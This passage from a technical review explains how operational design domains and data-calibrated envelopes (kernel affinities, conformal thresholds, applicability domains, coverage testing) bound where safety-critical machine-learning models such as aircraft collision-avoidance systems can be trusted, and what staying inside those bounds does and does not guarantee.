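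Two further categories are more troublesome because the data satisfy every written limit but still don't belong. An *inlier* falls within the limits because of a mistake in handling the data. In the takeoff example, an aircraft at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet is outside the ODD. If a scaling error changes the altitude to 2,000 feet, the data pass the check and the model responds as if the aircraft were near the ground. A second, independent altitude sensor could expose the error.

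A *novelty* falls inside the ODD because the ODD lacks a parameter. The takeoff ODD uses only altitude and Mach number. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number on a hot day. If all the training data come from cooler weather, the model can respond wrongly to an input that looks ordinary. Adding air temperature to the ODD would solve this, but someone first has to realise that temperature matters.

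Kaakai and colleagues point out that an envelope check may be unable to detect novelties at all, because developers would already have included the missing condition if they could measure it and knew it mattered. The remaining ways to find such conditions are expert review, testing and experience in service. Sometimes the model's output is so far out of range that a separate monitor catches it, but the monitor misses wrong answers that are plausible.

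### Testing the whole envelope

Once the envelope has been specified, someone has to show that the tests cover it. EASA asks for test data that cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) with the necessary completeness, but doesn't define how much is necessary.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict definition of coverage. It divides each parameter's range into bins and considers every combination of one bin from each parameter. A combination is covered if at least one test falls in it, and coverage is sufficient only when every relevant combination is covered.

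The number of combinations grows very quickly. Their case study is VerticalCAS, another collision avoidance system that gives vertical advice. They use 100 bins for the relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical rate, 60 for the time to closest approach and 9 for the previous advice. That gives

100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

An envelope with 14 parameters and only 10 bins for each would have 100 trillion.

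Stefani and colleagues reduce the number in two steps. They first fix the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical rate, which leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations. Then they remove encounters that can't end in a near-collision, or that they consider harmless. The other aircraft flies level and their own can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. A near-collision means that the vertical gap falls to 100 feet. With τ seconds left, the largest gap (in feet) that still matters is therefore

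h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 τ),

where 1,500 feet is the limit of the ODD. At 10 seconds, for example, they can ignore any gap above 633 feet. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. This leaves 76,416 combinations.

They then counted how many of these combinations their earlier simulations had covered. The 1.97 million rows of data fell into only 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, so the low figure is unsurprising, but it shows that a large number of tests can cover very little when most of them repeat similar conditions. The method also lists every missing combination, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

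Coverage was 3.36% before the developers removed irrelevant encounters and lower afterwards, even though the number of missing combinations fell from 185,545 to 74,415. A coverage percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which combinations the developers left out.

Stefani and colleagues fix the other aircraft's vertical rate, which restricts their argument to encounters with an aircraft in level flight, although the ODD permits climbs and descents. They also exclude aircraft that are moving apart, which seems questionable because bad advice could make such an encounter dangerous. They present the study as a proof of concept, and a real application would have to let at least the vertical rate vary.

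As Stefani and colleagues stress, even full coverage shows only that someone has tested each combination. One test per combination is weak evidence that the model behaves correctly there. If a model fails on 5% of the cases within a combination, a single test will miss the problem 95% of the time.

### Adding probabilities to the envelope

Covering every combination once gives common and rare conditions equal weight. But a model's accuracy in use also depends on how often each condition occurs, as the pooled scores in the previous section showed.

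Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A test on 900 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, and one on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86%. In Germany there are about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on randomly chosen German pets would be

(4/7) × 95% + (3/7) × 85% ≈ 90.7%.

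Every photograph in both test sets is inside the envelope, so checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong. A mismatch in distribution only shows up across many inputs. EASA's monitoring objective EXP-05 covers both range and distribution, so meeting it means checking groups of inputs as well as single ones.

Wiesbrock divides the ODD into classes and gives each class a probability. A complex ODD has too many combinations of conditions for experts to fill in every probability by hand, so they instead specify how common each condition is on its own and use functions to describe dependencies, such as summer days tending to be warmer than winter ones. An algorithm then constructs a joint distribution that fits both. Wiesbrock's example covers the weather, tracks, signals and road crossings that an automatic train might meet. The figures can come from existing statistics, such as weather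 records, so experts can write much of the distribution before they collect any data for the model.

With such a distribution, testers can draw cases at random in the proportions expected in use. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of passing 299 random tests in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So 299 random tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how many parameters the envelope has, whereas the number of bin combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

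The disadvantage of random tests is that the result is an average. If a dangerous condition occurs in one case in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 299 tests will include it. A safety-critical system therefore needs both random tests to estimate overall fidelity and coverage tests to find failures in rare conditions.

With a distribution, an evaluator can also reuse old results when conditions change. For example, the evaluator can calculate without a new test that the classifier's accuracy would be 90% if half the photographs showed dogs. But this works only if the error rate within each class stays the same. If the model is worse on black dogs and the new customers own more of them, the estimate will be too high unless the classes separate dogs by colour. Wiesbrock's rule is to subdivide until the failure rate is likely to be uniform within each class. He admits that this is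 hardly possible to do systematically, and recommends making the classes as fine as is practical.

### Intended use and intended purpose

Medical device law limits use mainly through a statement of purpose. In the United States, a device's *intended use* is its general purpose, and its *indications for use* specify the disease or condition and the patients it is for. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation uses the term *intended purpose* for the use the manufacturer specifies on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in the clinical evaluation. The EU AI Act defines the term similarly for AI systems in general, and includes "the specific context and conditions of use".

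The invented statement "This software helps radiologists find lung nodules on chest CT scans of adults" specifies the task, the user, the type of scan and the patients. A program can read the patient's age and the type of scan from the image file, but the file doesn't show whether a radiologist is also examining the scan.

The statement also leaves out measurable conditions that could affect the model, such as the thickness of the image slices, the radiation dose and blur from the patient's movement. A scan with unusually thick slices is within the intended use even if nobody has tested the model on one. An ODD would need a limit for slice thickness, and someone would have to justify the number. Manufacturers can bring the statement closer to an ODD by adding such limits to the instructions, for example by listing compatible scanners and settings.

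An ODD can't replace the statement, though. A scan may satisfy every technical limit even if the hospital uses the software to screen healthy people and the manufacturer evaluated it only on patients with symptoms. Nodules are rarer in healthy people, so a larger share of the alarms will be false, even if the images look the same. An envelope for a medical model has to include the purpose and patient population as well as image properties.

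### Which rules apply

Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that suit the setting in which the system will operate, and to state in their instructions the accuracy they have tested and any known circumstances that could affect it. These duties overlap with writing an envelope, but the Act doesn't require numerical ranges or an automatic check, so a developer could describe the circumstances in words. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the requirements to a list of sensitive uses from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, so they may have changed.

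Most of the Act does not apply directly to aviation products. Instead, it requires lawmakers to take these requirements into account in aviation rules. EASA responded with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in the aviation domains that the Act identifies. EASA intends to extend the framework to other domains later. NPA 2025-07 was still a proposal in September 2026.

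Much of the technical detail will come from an industry standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983. It will describe a process for developing and certifying aviation products that use AI, and Kaakai and colleagues expect it to adopt their categories of data. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues still expected it to be first published later that year. They also found EASA's guidance unclear on whether developers may derive an ODD from collected data or must derive it from the requirements of the whole system. They chose to derive theirs from the requirements.

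## How is an envelope calibrated from data?

Experts often know the range of each parameter but not how the parameters limit one another. Developers can draw an envelope around the combinations that occur in records of real operation. They then have to decide where to put the boundary, and the methods for doing this require different data.

| Method | Where the boundary lies | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
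| Kernel-based envelope | At a minimum closeness to recorded contexts | Records of operation, preferably with some contexts known to be outside |
| Distance cut-off | At a maximum distance from the training data | The model's training data |
| Performance boundary | Where errors or decisions become unacceptable | Correct answers, or a trusted model for comparison |

### Kernels around recorded contexts

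Christensen and colleagues build an envelope from recorded contexts, which they call *anchor points*. Each anchor has a *kernel*, a function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The kernel's value at a context x is the *local affinity*,

αᵢ(x) = exp( −½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ² ),

where xₖ is the context's value for parameter k, xᵢₖ is the anchor's value, and σᵢₖ is the kernel's width for that parameter. One width from the anchor, the local affinity is about 0.61, and at three widths it is about 0.01.

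The method has six steps:

1. Sort the records into contexts inside the envelope and contexts outside it.
2. Set some of the inside records aside at random.
3. Merge duplicates among the remaining inside records and use the result as anchors.
4. Calculate the kernel widths from the distances between anchors.
5. Shrink any kernels that reach too close to the outside contexts.
6. Set the membership threshold with the records from step 2.

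The threshold has to be set after step 5, because shrinking kernels lowers the affinity of some inside contexts and an earlier threshold could exclude too many of them. The records used to set it have to be removed from the pool before the merging, because they must reflect how often each context actually occurs.

Merging repeated records keeps them from distorting the envelope. If a system logs the same state a thousand times, the copies raise the affinity around it and make the typical distance between anchors look smaller. Christensen and colleagues tested this on a ring-shaped envelope. They measured overlap as the area shared by two regions divided by the total area covered by the two regions. Duplicates reduced the overlap with the duplicate-free envelope to 0.69, and merging them raised it to 0.94.

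The kernel widths depend on d̃, the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour. The widest possible kernel is d̃√(ln N) wide, where N is the number of anchors, or 2.6 d̃ for 1,000 anchors. The width falls exponentially as the nearest neighbour gets further away. With a single parameter, the kernel is 1.6 d̃ wide for an anchor at the median distance from its neighbour, and only 0.36 d̃ wide for one at four times that distance. Kernels therefore overlap where records are dense, while an isolated record, which may be a mistake, adds only a small separate region to the envelope.

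The *combined affinity* of a context is

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)).

If two anchors are close enough to matter and give local affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The combined affinity never exceeds 1, whereas adding the two would give 1.1. The same formula gives the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs, but an affinity of 0.8 doesn't mean that the context has an 80% chance of being inside the envelope.

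### Excluding known outside contexts

Suppose the developers learn that the context with an affinity of 0.8 is outside the envelope. They choose a maximum affinity ξ for outside contexts, say 0.1. An algorithm finds the outside context with the highest affinity and the kernel that contributes most to that affinity, then multiplies the kernel's squared widths by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. It repeats this until every outside context has an affinity of at most ξ.

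With a factor of 0.5, each step squares the local affinity of the kernel it shrinks. The first step turns 0.6 into 0.36, which lowers the combined affinity from 0.8 to 0.68. The second turns 0.5 into 0.25, which lowers the combined affinity to 0.52. After five steps, the local affinities are about 0.02 and 0.06, and the combined affinity is 0.08. Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always ends.

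A kernel shrinks in every direction, so it also stops covering some contexts that belong in the envelope. In 72 test configurations, up to 5% of the inside contexts that had passed the check failed it after the adjustment. The adjustment guarantees exclusion only of the recorded outside contexts, so the envelope may still include a dangerous condition that nobody has recorded as outside.

### Setting the membership threshold

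Christensen and colleagues set the threshold ζ, the lowest combined affinity that counts as inside, by *split-conformal calibration*. It uses the ranks of the n records from step 2. They choose a false-exclusion budget ε, calculate

k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋,

and take the k-th smallest affinity among those records as ζ. The brackets mean rounding down. With 99 records and a budget of 5%, k = 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-smallest affinity.

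This works because a new inside context from the same source as the other 99 is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked by affinity. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest five places, so the chance of a false exclusion is at most 5%. This guarantee doesn't limit false admissions, and it fails if the contexts in use differ from the ones set aside. A 5% budget needs at least 19 records, because with fewer, k = 0 and there is no threshold. A 1% budget needs at least 99.

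In simulations with budgets of 1%, 5% and 10%, the false-exclusion rates were 0.6–1.1%, 4.9–5.2% and 9.9–10.4%. The same thresholds excluded 93.6–99.8% of the outside contexts.

A round number such as 0.5 can be a very poor threshold, because many small contributions add up. A hundred kernels, each with a local affinity of only 0.02, give a combined affinity of 0.87. In a test with five parameters, a threshold of 0.5 admitted 86% of the outside contexts. For two aviation systems, a 10% budget produced thresholds of 0.992 and 0.986.

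### Tests on envelopes with known shapes

Christensen and colleagues compared their method with standard *one-class* methods, which learn a region only from examples inside it. A Gaussian mixture describes the data as a few bell-shaped clusters, and a kernel density estimate measures how common each context is. A one-class support vector machine fits a flexible boundary around the data. The simplest method, the convex hull, is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every anchor.

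The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which measure how well each method ranks contexts inside the envelope above those outside it, across all thresholds. Precision is the share of admitted contexts that are truly inside, and recall is the share of inside contexts that the method admits. A perfect score is 1. Every test used 1,000 anchors.

| Method | Ring | Two discs | Banana shape | Five parameters |
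|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-based envelope | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Distance to nearest anchors | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Convex hull | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

The Gaussian mixture beat the kernel-based envelope on all four shapes, and simple distance to the nearest anchors did about as well, so accuracy is not the reason to prefer kernels. Christensen and colleagues argue that their method suits certification because the same records always produce the same envelope, regardless of their order, and because it has a definite procedure for excluding contexts known to lie outside the envelope. They measured the effect of record order only for their own method, so that comparison is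 incomplete.

The convex hull did badly because it fills in empty space, such as the whole gap between two separate discs. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) gives the example of training points on a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle. An overlap figure alone may not reveal this problem. On the ring, the hull's overlap with the true envelope was 0.898 and the kernels' was 0.892 at a threshold of 0.5, because the hole is only a sixteenth of the disc. But the hull's false admissions were on average 0.36 units from the true boundary, compared with 0.14 for the kernels, whose errors formed a thin rim.

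Kernels are less accurate on narrow diagonal envelopes because kernel widths follow the parameter axes. With 1,000 anchors, the overlap was 0.92 for a horizontal band, 0.81 for a diagonal one and 0.74 for a steeper one. The tilted bands were also thinner, which may explain part of the decline. Adding anchors improved the overlap at every angle.

### Results for collision avoidance

The two aviation systems were VerticalCAS, the collision avoidance system from the previous section, and its horizontal counterpart. Earlier research had defined their envelopes, so Christensen and colleagues could compare the result with a known answer. They used 622,110 anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. For each system, they generated a million test contexts, half spread evenly over slightly widened parameter ranges and half close to the anchors.

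With a false-exclusion budget of 10%, more than 99% of the contexts that the check admitted were truly inside the envelope. However, it wrongly excluded 41% of the inside contexts for the vertical system and 54% for the horizontal one, far more than the budget allows. This doesn't break the conformal guarantee, because the budget applies to contexts distributed like those in the records. The test contexts were instead spread over the whole known envelope, including large parts that the records don't cover. An envelope calibrated from data will be too small wherever data are missing. This error is cautious, but it could leave a pilot without advice in conditions the system handles well.

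In another experiment, the researchers shrank the vertical system's envelope by excluding encounters with at most 300 feet of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds to closest approach. A real collision avoidance system has to work in that region, so they excluded it only to test the method. On new contexts from the excluded region, the false-admission rate was 54.7% for the convex hull and 4.2% for the kernels. The kernels' rate fell to 0.55% when the developers supplied examples from the region as outside contexts.

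An exact check evaluates every kernel for every new context, which could strain an aircraft's computer. However, 5,000 randomly chosen anchors reproduced the vertical envelope almost as well as all 622,110. Angles are also a problem, because the kernels treat bearings of 179° and −179° as 358° apart when they are only 2° apart.

The method never uses the model's outputs. If the records include flights in unsafe conditions and nobody has labelled those flights as outside the envelope, the envelope will include those conditions.

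### The area of applicability in mapping

Ecologists often train a model on measurements from a few hundred places and use it to map a continent. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) propose restricting such a map to the model's *area of applicability*, the places similar enough to the training data for the model's measured error to apply.

They first put all the input variables on a common scale and multiply each by its importance to the model. For a new place k, they then compute a *dissimilarity index*,

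DIₖ = dₖ / d̄,

where dₖ is the distance to the nearest training point and d̄ is the average distance between all pairs of training points. These are distances between input values such as temperature and rainfall, so two places on different continents can be close together. In one of their illustrations, the nearest training point is 114.05 units away and the average is 124.1, which gives an index of 0.92.

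The threshold comes from cross-validation, a common way to estimate a model's error. The developers divide the training data into groups called folds, then predict each fold with a model trained on the others. Meyer and Pebesma compute the index of every training point relative to the nearest point in a *different* fold. They discard values that exceed the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and use the largest remaining value as the threshold. If those percentiles are 0.20 and 0.36, the cut-off is 0.36 + 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.60, and the threshold is the largest training value up to 0.60. The area therefore extends about as far from the training data as cross-validation has tested the model. The preprint (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) used the 95th percentile instead.

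They tested the final rule on 972 simulated maps of Europe, for which they knew the true value everywhere. On average, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error, and the error outside was much larger. In one case with 50 training points, the cross-validation error was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside.

The choice of folds changes both the area and the error. In another simulation, 500 training points lay in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, nearly every point had a close neighbour from its own cluster in another fold, so the threshold was low and the area small. The estimated error was 0.019 and the true error inside the area was 0.022. When whole clusters formed the folds, the area was much larger, the estimated error was 0.036 and the true error was 0.046. Each estimate was roughly right for its own area, but using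 the smaller estimate for the larger area would report less than half the true error.

The same choice matters with real data. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) mapped the number of plant species across South America from clustered field surveys in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*. Random folds gave an error of 24 species, while folds that imitated the distances over which the model would have to predict gave 33.

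The dissimilarity index depends only on the nearest training point, so one isolated measurement can bring a whole neighbourhood into the area. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) adds a count of all training points within the threshold distance. In a simulation with 100 randomly placed measurements, an error estimate based on this count explained 74% of the variation in the true error, compared with 57% for the index. With clustered measurements, the figures were 71% and 40%. On a map of South American plant species, the western Amazon had a low index but few similar training points. The count doesn't yet affect the boundary of the area, so users have to look at it separately.

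### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists faced this problem earlier, with models that predict a compound's toxicity or other properties from its structure. They call the envelope an *applicability domain*, and the OECD's principles for validating such models require one. A common rule, which *Towards a generalized toxicity prediction model for oxide nanomaterials* uses, accepts a compound i only if

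Dᵢ ≤ D̄ + Z s.

Dᵢ is the compound's average distance to its k nearest training compounds. D̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between each training compound and its k nearest neighbours. If D̄ is 2.0, s is 0.6 and Z has its usual value of 0.5, the cut-off is 2.3.

The value of Z is a convention. *Deep Learning-driven research for drug discovery*, a malaria study, also uses 0.5 and describes the parameter as arbitrary. With Z at 0.5, about 31% of the training compounds would fall outside their own domain if k is 1 and the distances follow a normal distribution. A chemist who wanted a known false-exclusion rate could apply the conformal rule to the same distance measure, using compounds held out of training.

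Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, wrote that nobody had yet found an optimal method, and chemists still have many to choose from. The software library *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) offers eleven, including boxes, convex hulls and nearest-neighbour distances. Another is *leverage*,

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where x holds the new compound's properties and X those of the training compounds. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) describes leverage as a measure of how far a point is from the centre of the training data. It is based on the Mahalanobis distance, which also sets the cut-off in a monitor that researchers have tested in flight. Like a convex hull, leverage can't detect a hole in the middle of the data. With centred data, the middle of an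 empty ring has the lowest leverage of all.

Every distance method also depends on how its user measures distance. For example, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, makes essentially the same predictions if an input is replaced by its logarithm. Meyer and Pebesma point out in their preprint that the area of applicability can nevertheless change considerably.

Distances also become less informative as the number of parameters grows. Suppose the parameters are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. With two parameters, 95% of the distances between random pairs of points lie between about 0.3 and 3.8, so some points are clearly closer than others. With 100 parameters, 95% lie between about 12 and 16. Almost every point is about equally far from every other, so a small change to the cut-off can admit or reject most of them. Real parameters usually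 vary together, which makes the problem less severe. Weighting parameters by importance also helps, though Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge it has no formal statistical justification.

### Boundaries based on performance

A distance cut-off is easier to justify if the developers check how accurate the model is at different distances. *QSAR Models for Predicting Oral Bioavailability and Volume of Distribution* measures each compound's average similarity to the three most similar training compounds, then examines the precision of the predictions at different cut-offs. *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* compares several kinds of domain by how much accuracy improves when compounds outside the domain are removed, and by the share of compounds that remain, which is the admission rate.

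Meyer and Pebesma also relate the dissimilarity index to the model's error, so a user can choose the largest acceptable error and find the matching cut-off. Across their 972 simulations, the resulting estimates explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true error within the area, so the cut-off is a weak guide to the error at any particular place. This approach also needs correct answers for cases at every distance, and those answers are scarcest near the boundary. After drawing the boundary, the developers need new cases to measure fidelity inside it, for the reasons given earlier.

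*Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* replaces the correct answers with a trusted model that is too slow for everyday use. It looks for the contexts in which a cheap model leads to the same decision. If D is the decision rule, m_h the trusted model and m_s the cheap one, the region of validity is

V = { x in F : D(m_h(x)) = D(m_s(x)) },

where F is the set of contexts that satisfy known constraints. For numerical decisions, such as a braking force, the two only have to agree within a tolerance.

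Comparing decisions can give a very different region from comparing predictions. Suppose the two models' predictions of a distant car's future position differ by five metres. The difference doesn't matter if both predictions lead to the decision to stay in lane. But when a gap is barely large enough for a lane change, a difference of ten centimetres could change the decision.

The example is a car on a three-lane motorway with six others around it. The cheap model predicts each car's position from

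x(t) = ½at² + vt + x₀,

where a is its acceleration, v its velocity and x₀ its starting position. The trusted model simulates a controller for every car. The constraints include a minimum speed of 6 metres per second and gaps of at least 30 metres. A position counts as valid if both models make the car change lanes or neither does.

A *binary search* finds the boundary by starting with one valid position and one invalid position. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. Eight tests can locate a boundary in a 200-metre range to within a metre. The technique applies this search first to a car's position, then to its velocity at each valid position, and finally to its acceleration at each valid combination of position and velocity.

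The number of tests rises quickly with the number of parameters. If each search takes eight tests and the developers try 20 positions and 20 velocities, one car needs 8 + 160 + 3,200 = 3,368 tests, and each test requires running both models. A fourth parameter would multiply the last term by 20. The paper notes that binary search doesn't scale well and leaves better algorithms to later work.

Knowledge of physics can reduce the number of tests. The paper repeats an example of a machine that can't brake safely at 15,220 kg on a 19-degree slope. It will also fail if it is heavier on the same slope or if the slope is steeper at the same weight, so nobody has to test those cases. Likewise, if a test succeeds at 22,330 kg on a 6-degree slope, nobody has to test lighter machines on gentler slopes.

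Binary search relies on each range having a single boundary. If the low-compute model is valid near the car, invalid at middle distances and valid again further away, the search can miss one of the valid regions or wrongly include the invalid one. The search also varies one car at a time, so it may miss errors that arise only when two cars behave unusually together. Because the technique checks only for agreement with the trusted model, it counts a context as valid even when both models make the same wrong decision. The paper tests the technique on this one system and doesn't report how often the resulting region is wrong.

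## What does being inside the envelope guarantee?

"Inside the envelope" may mean that a context meets the written specification, that it resembles the data used to set the boundary, or that the model's error there stays below a stated limit. None of these claims implies the next.

### Specification, resemblance and performance

An input can be inside a model's operational envelope and still differ from the data the model trained on. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* gives the example of a neural network that looks for the runway in pictures taken during landing. Its operational design domain (ODD) has four conditions: the runway must have distinctive markings, the aircraft must be within the normal approach cone of exactly one runway, nothing may block the view, and it must be a clear day. None of these conditions concerns the camera, so a picture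 full of electronic noise meets the specification if it shows a normal approach in good weather, even though the network trained only on clean computer-generated images. Adding a medium amount of noise to the 2,212 test images raised the share with an error from 20% to 60%.

Resembling the training data doesn't guarantee that an image meets the specification either. Of the 12,212 images originally available for training, 36% lay outside the ODD, and the researchers had to remove them.

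The network can also make an error on an image that passes both kinds of check. The researchers filtered the clean test images by the aircraft's position and attitude, and then by whether four properties of the image, such as brightness and saturation, were in the usual range for the training data. Together the filters rejected 35% of the images. The network made errors on 19.5% of the rest, barely below the 20.2% error rate without any filter.

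Four image properties are a crude measure of resemblance, and a finer one might have done better. But Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show that a network makes errors even on images that clearly resemble its training data. They tested a network on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 93.7%, so it got 6.3% wrong even though they came from the same source as its training data. As they brightened the images in steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These figures don't show at what point an image stops resembling the training data. A check that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

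### What a conformal threshold promises

Christensen and colleagues' conformal threshold is guaranteed to keep false exclusions within budget only if new inside contexts are *exchangeable* with the calibration records, meaning that every ordering of the combined contexts is equally likely. For example, contexts recorded in summer aren't exchangeable with contexts met in winter.

The conformal guarantee limits false exclusions even if the affinity score is useless, but it doesn't limit false admissions, which can be very common. If a developer replaced the score with a random number between 0 and 1, a 5% budget would put the threshold near 0.05. The check would wrongly exclude about 5% of inside contexts, as guaranteed, but it would also admit about 95% of outside contexts.

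The budget is also an average over all inside contexts. If 5% of them occur at night, a check that rejects every night-time context and no others stays within a 5% budget.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that, for tests of this kind, the guaranteed false-exclusion rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. A developer has only one calibration set, and its rate may be higher than the average. With 99 records and a 5% budget, the true rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and it exceeds 8% for roughly one calibration set in ten. With 999 records, the standard deviation is 0.7 points.

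A guarantee for each individual context would be better. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The rate holds on average over all cases, and an exact guarantee for each case is impossible without assumptions about the distribution of the data. When inputs vary continuously, any method that offered such a guarantee would have to return sets too broad to be useful, according to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025). With continuous inputs, two cases almost never share exactly the same input, so there are no comparable cases to calibrate on.

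The developer can provide guarantees for a few groups by naming the groups in advance and calibrating a separate threshold for each. Each group then needs enough calibration records of its own to give a stable rate.

A limit on the model's average error has the same weakness. Suppose 400 of the 8,000 inside cases in the earlier monthly example occurred at night and included 100 of the 160 errors. The error rate at night would be 25%, although the average across all inside cases was 2%.

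### The domain a network has learned

A written ODD describes the world in terms that people use, such as rain, road layout and lane markings. A network receives arrays of numbers, and the distinctions it has learned may not match those terms. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid's position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference on computer safety, argues that relying too heavily on the written domain leads to false confidence. It shows a painted wall that an object detector labelled as a bus. A limit on weather, light or road type wouldn't exclude street art. Conversely, fog and rain are hard for people but may not be equally hard for a network.

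Ryan and McDermid propose using the written domain to design the network, then interrogating the trained network to find its learned domain, where it really works. Developers would handle each gap between the two domains with a safeguard elsewhere in the system if they could, and retrain only if the risk were severe and no safeguard were more effective. Retraining can change the learned domain, so the safety analysis might have to be redone. Ryan and McDermid admit they don't know how feasible the interrogation is.

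The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) separates the gaps by cause, using the example of a traffic sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD), while a rare European sign is inside it, but the network may not have learned the rare sign because it appears in very few training images. The network may also have failed to learn some other sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. More images would help with the rare sign, but to fix the last problem the developers need to change how they train the network.

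The right answer can also change while the inputs stay the same, which Hodge and colleagues call *concept shift*. Suppose doctors revise the criteria for a disease. New scans still look like the old ones, so they meet the specification and resemble the calibration data, and a check on the inputs can't detect that some of them now have a different correct diagnosis.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, attempt something close to the interrogation that Ryan and McDermid had in mind. Their network locates four reference points on a runway, such as its corners. They decompose its internal activity into 512 recurring patterns. They call a pattern *content* if it behaves the same way in images from two simulators and two satellite sources, and *style* if it doesn't. In the examples they inspected, content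 patterns followed the structure of the runway and style patterns followed the look of a particular source. The network's last layer gives almost all of its weight to content patterns, which suggests the network relies mainly on the runway.

An image may lie well inside the ODD and raise no alarm at the output, yet contain too few of the features the network needs. Valentin and colleagues propose discarding the prediction in that case. However, their test for content will also count a pattern as content if it follows a misleading regularity shared by all four image sources.

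### The competence envelope

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, define a *competence envelope* that requires evidence about a model's internal workings as well as its predictions. The envelope is a region in a space with four coordinates: how far the data have drifted since training, how scarce the training data were, how much of the data is corrupted, and how limited the computing resources are. Each point describes a whole deployment, such as a model trained on 2,400 messages from January and used in March, whereas the contexts in earlier sections described single cases.

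The envelope is the set of points ω at which two guarantees hold:

K = { ω : C(ω) ≥ 1 − α and F(ω) ≥ 1 − β }.

C is *coverage*, the share of conformal prediction sets that contain the correct answer. F is *explanation fidelity*, which measures how closely the model's explanation matches a reference. Each explanation is a profile of how strongly a model relies on each input feature. F equals 1 − S, where S is the cosine distance between the two profiles. S is 0 when the model relies on the features in the same proportions as the reference, and it grows as the proportions change.

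Shakhovska and colleagues' main experiment uses 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war. They trained a simple linear classifier on messages from January 2026 to predict from the text whether people will forward a message often, then tested it on each month up to May. A point counts as inside the envelope if coverage is at least 0.88 and S is at most 0.20.

| | 300 training messages | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
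|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in January | 0.906 | 0.926 | 0.933 | 0.953 |
| Coverage in February | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| Coverage in March | 0.894 | 0.892 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Coverage in April | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.839 | 0.832 |
| Coverage in May | 0.843 | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.810 |
| S in every month | 0.330 | 0.238 | 0.180 | 0.128 |

Only the points for January and February with 2,400 or 4,000 training messages are inside the envelope. Coverage fails as time passes and fidelity fails when training data are scarce, so checking only one would accept points that fail the other. This independence is partly built into the measurement, because S depends on the weights of a model trained in January and so can't change with the month of testing.

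A model inside this envelope can still be inaccurate. In February, the model trained on 2,400 messages had a coverage of 0.89 but gave the right answer only 75% of the time. A prediction set can contain both possible answers, in which case it always includes the correct one. Coverage can even be higher for a less accurate model. In May, the model trained on 300 messages had higher coverage than the one trained on 4,000, but lower accuracy (61% compared with 66%).

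### Does the envelope have a single boundary?

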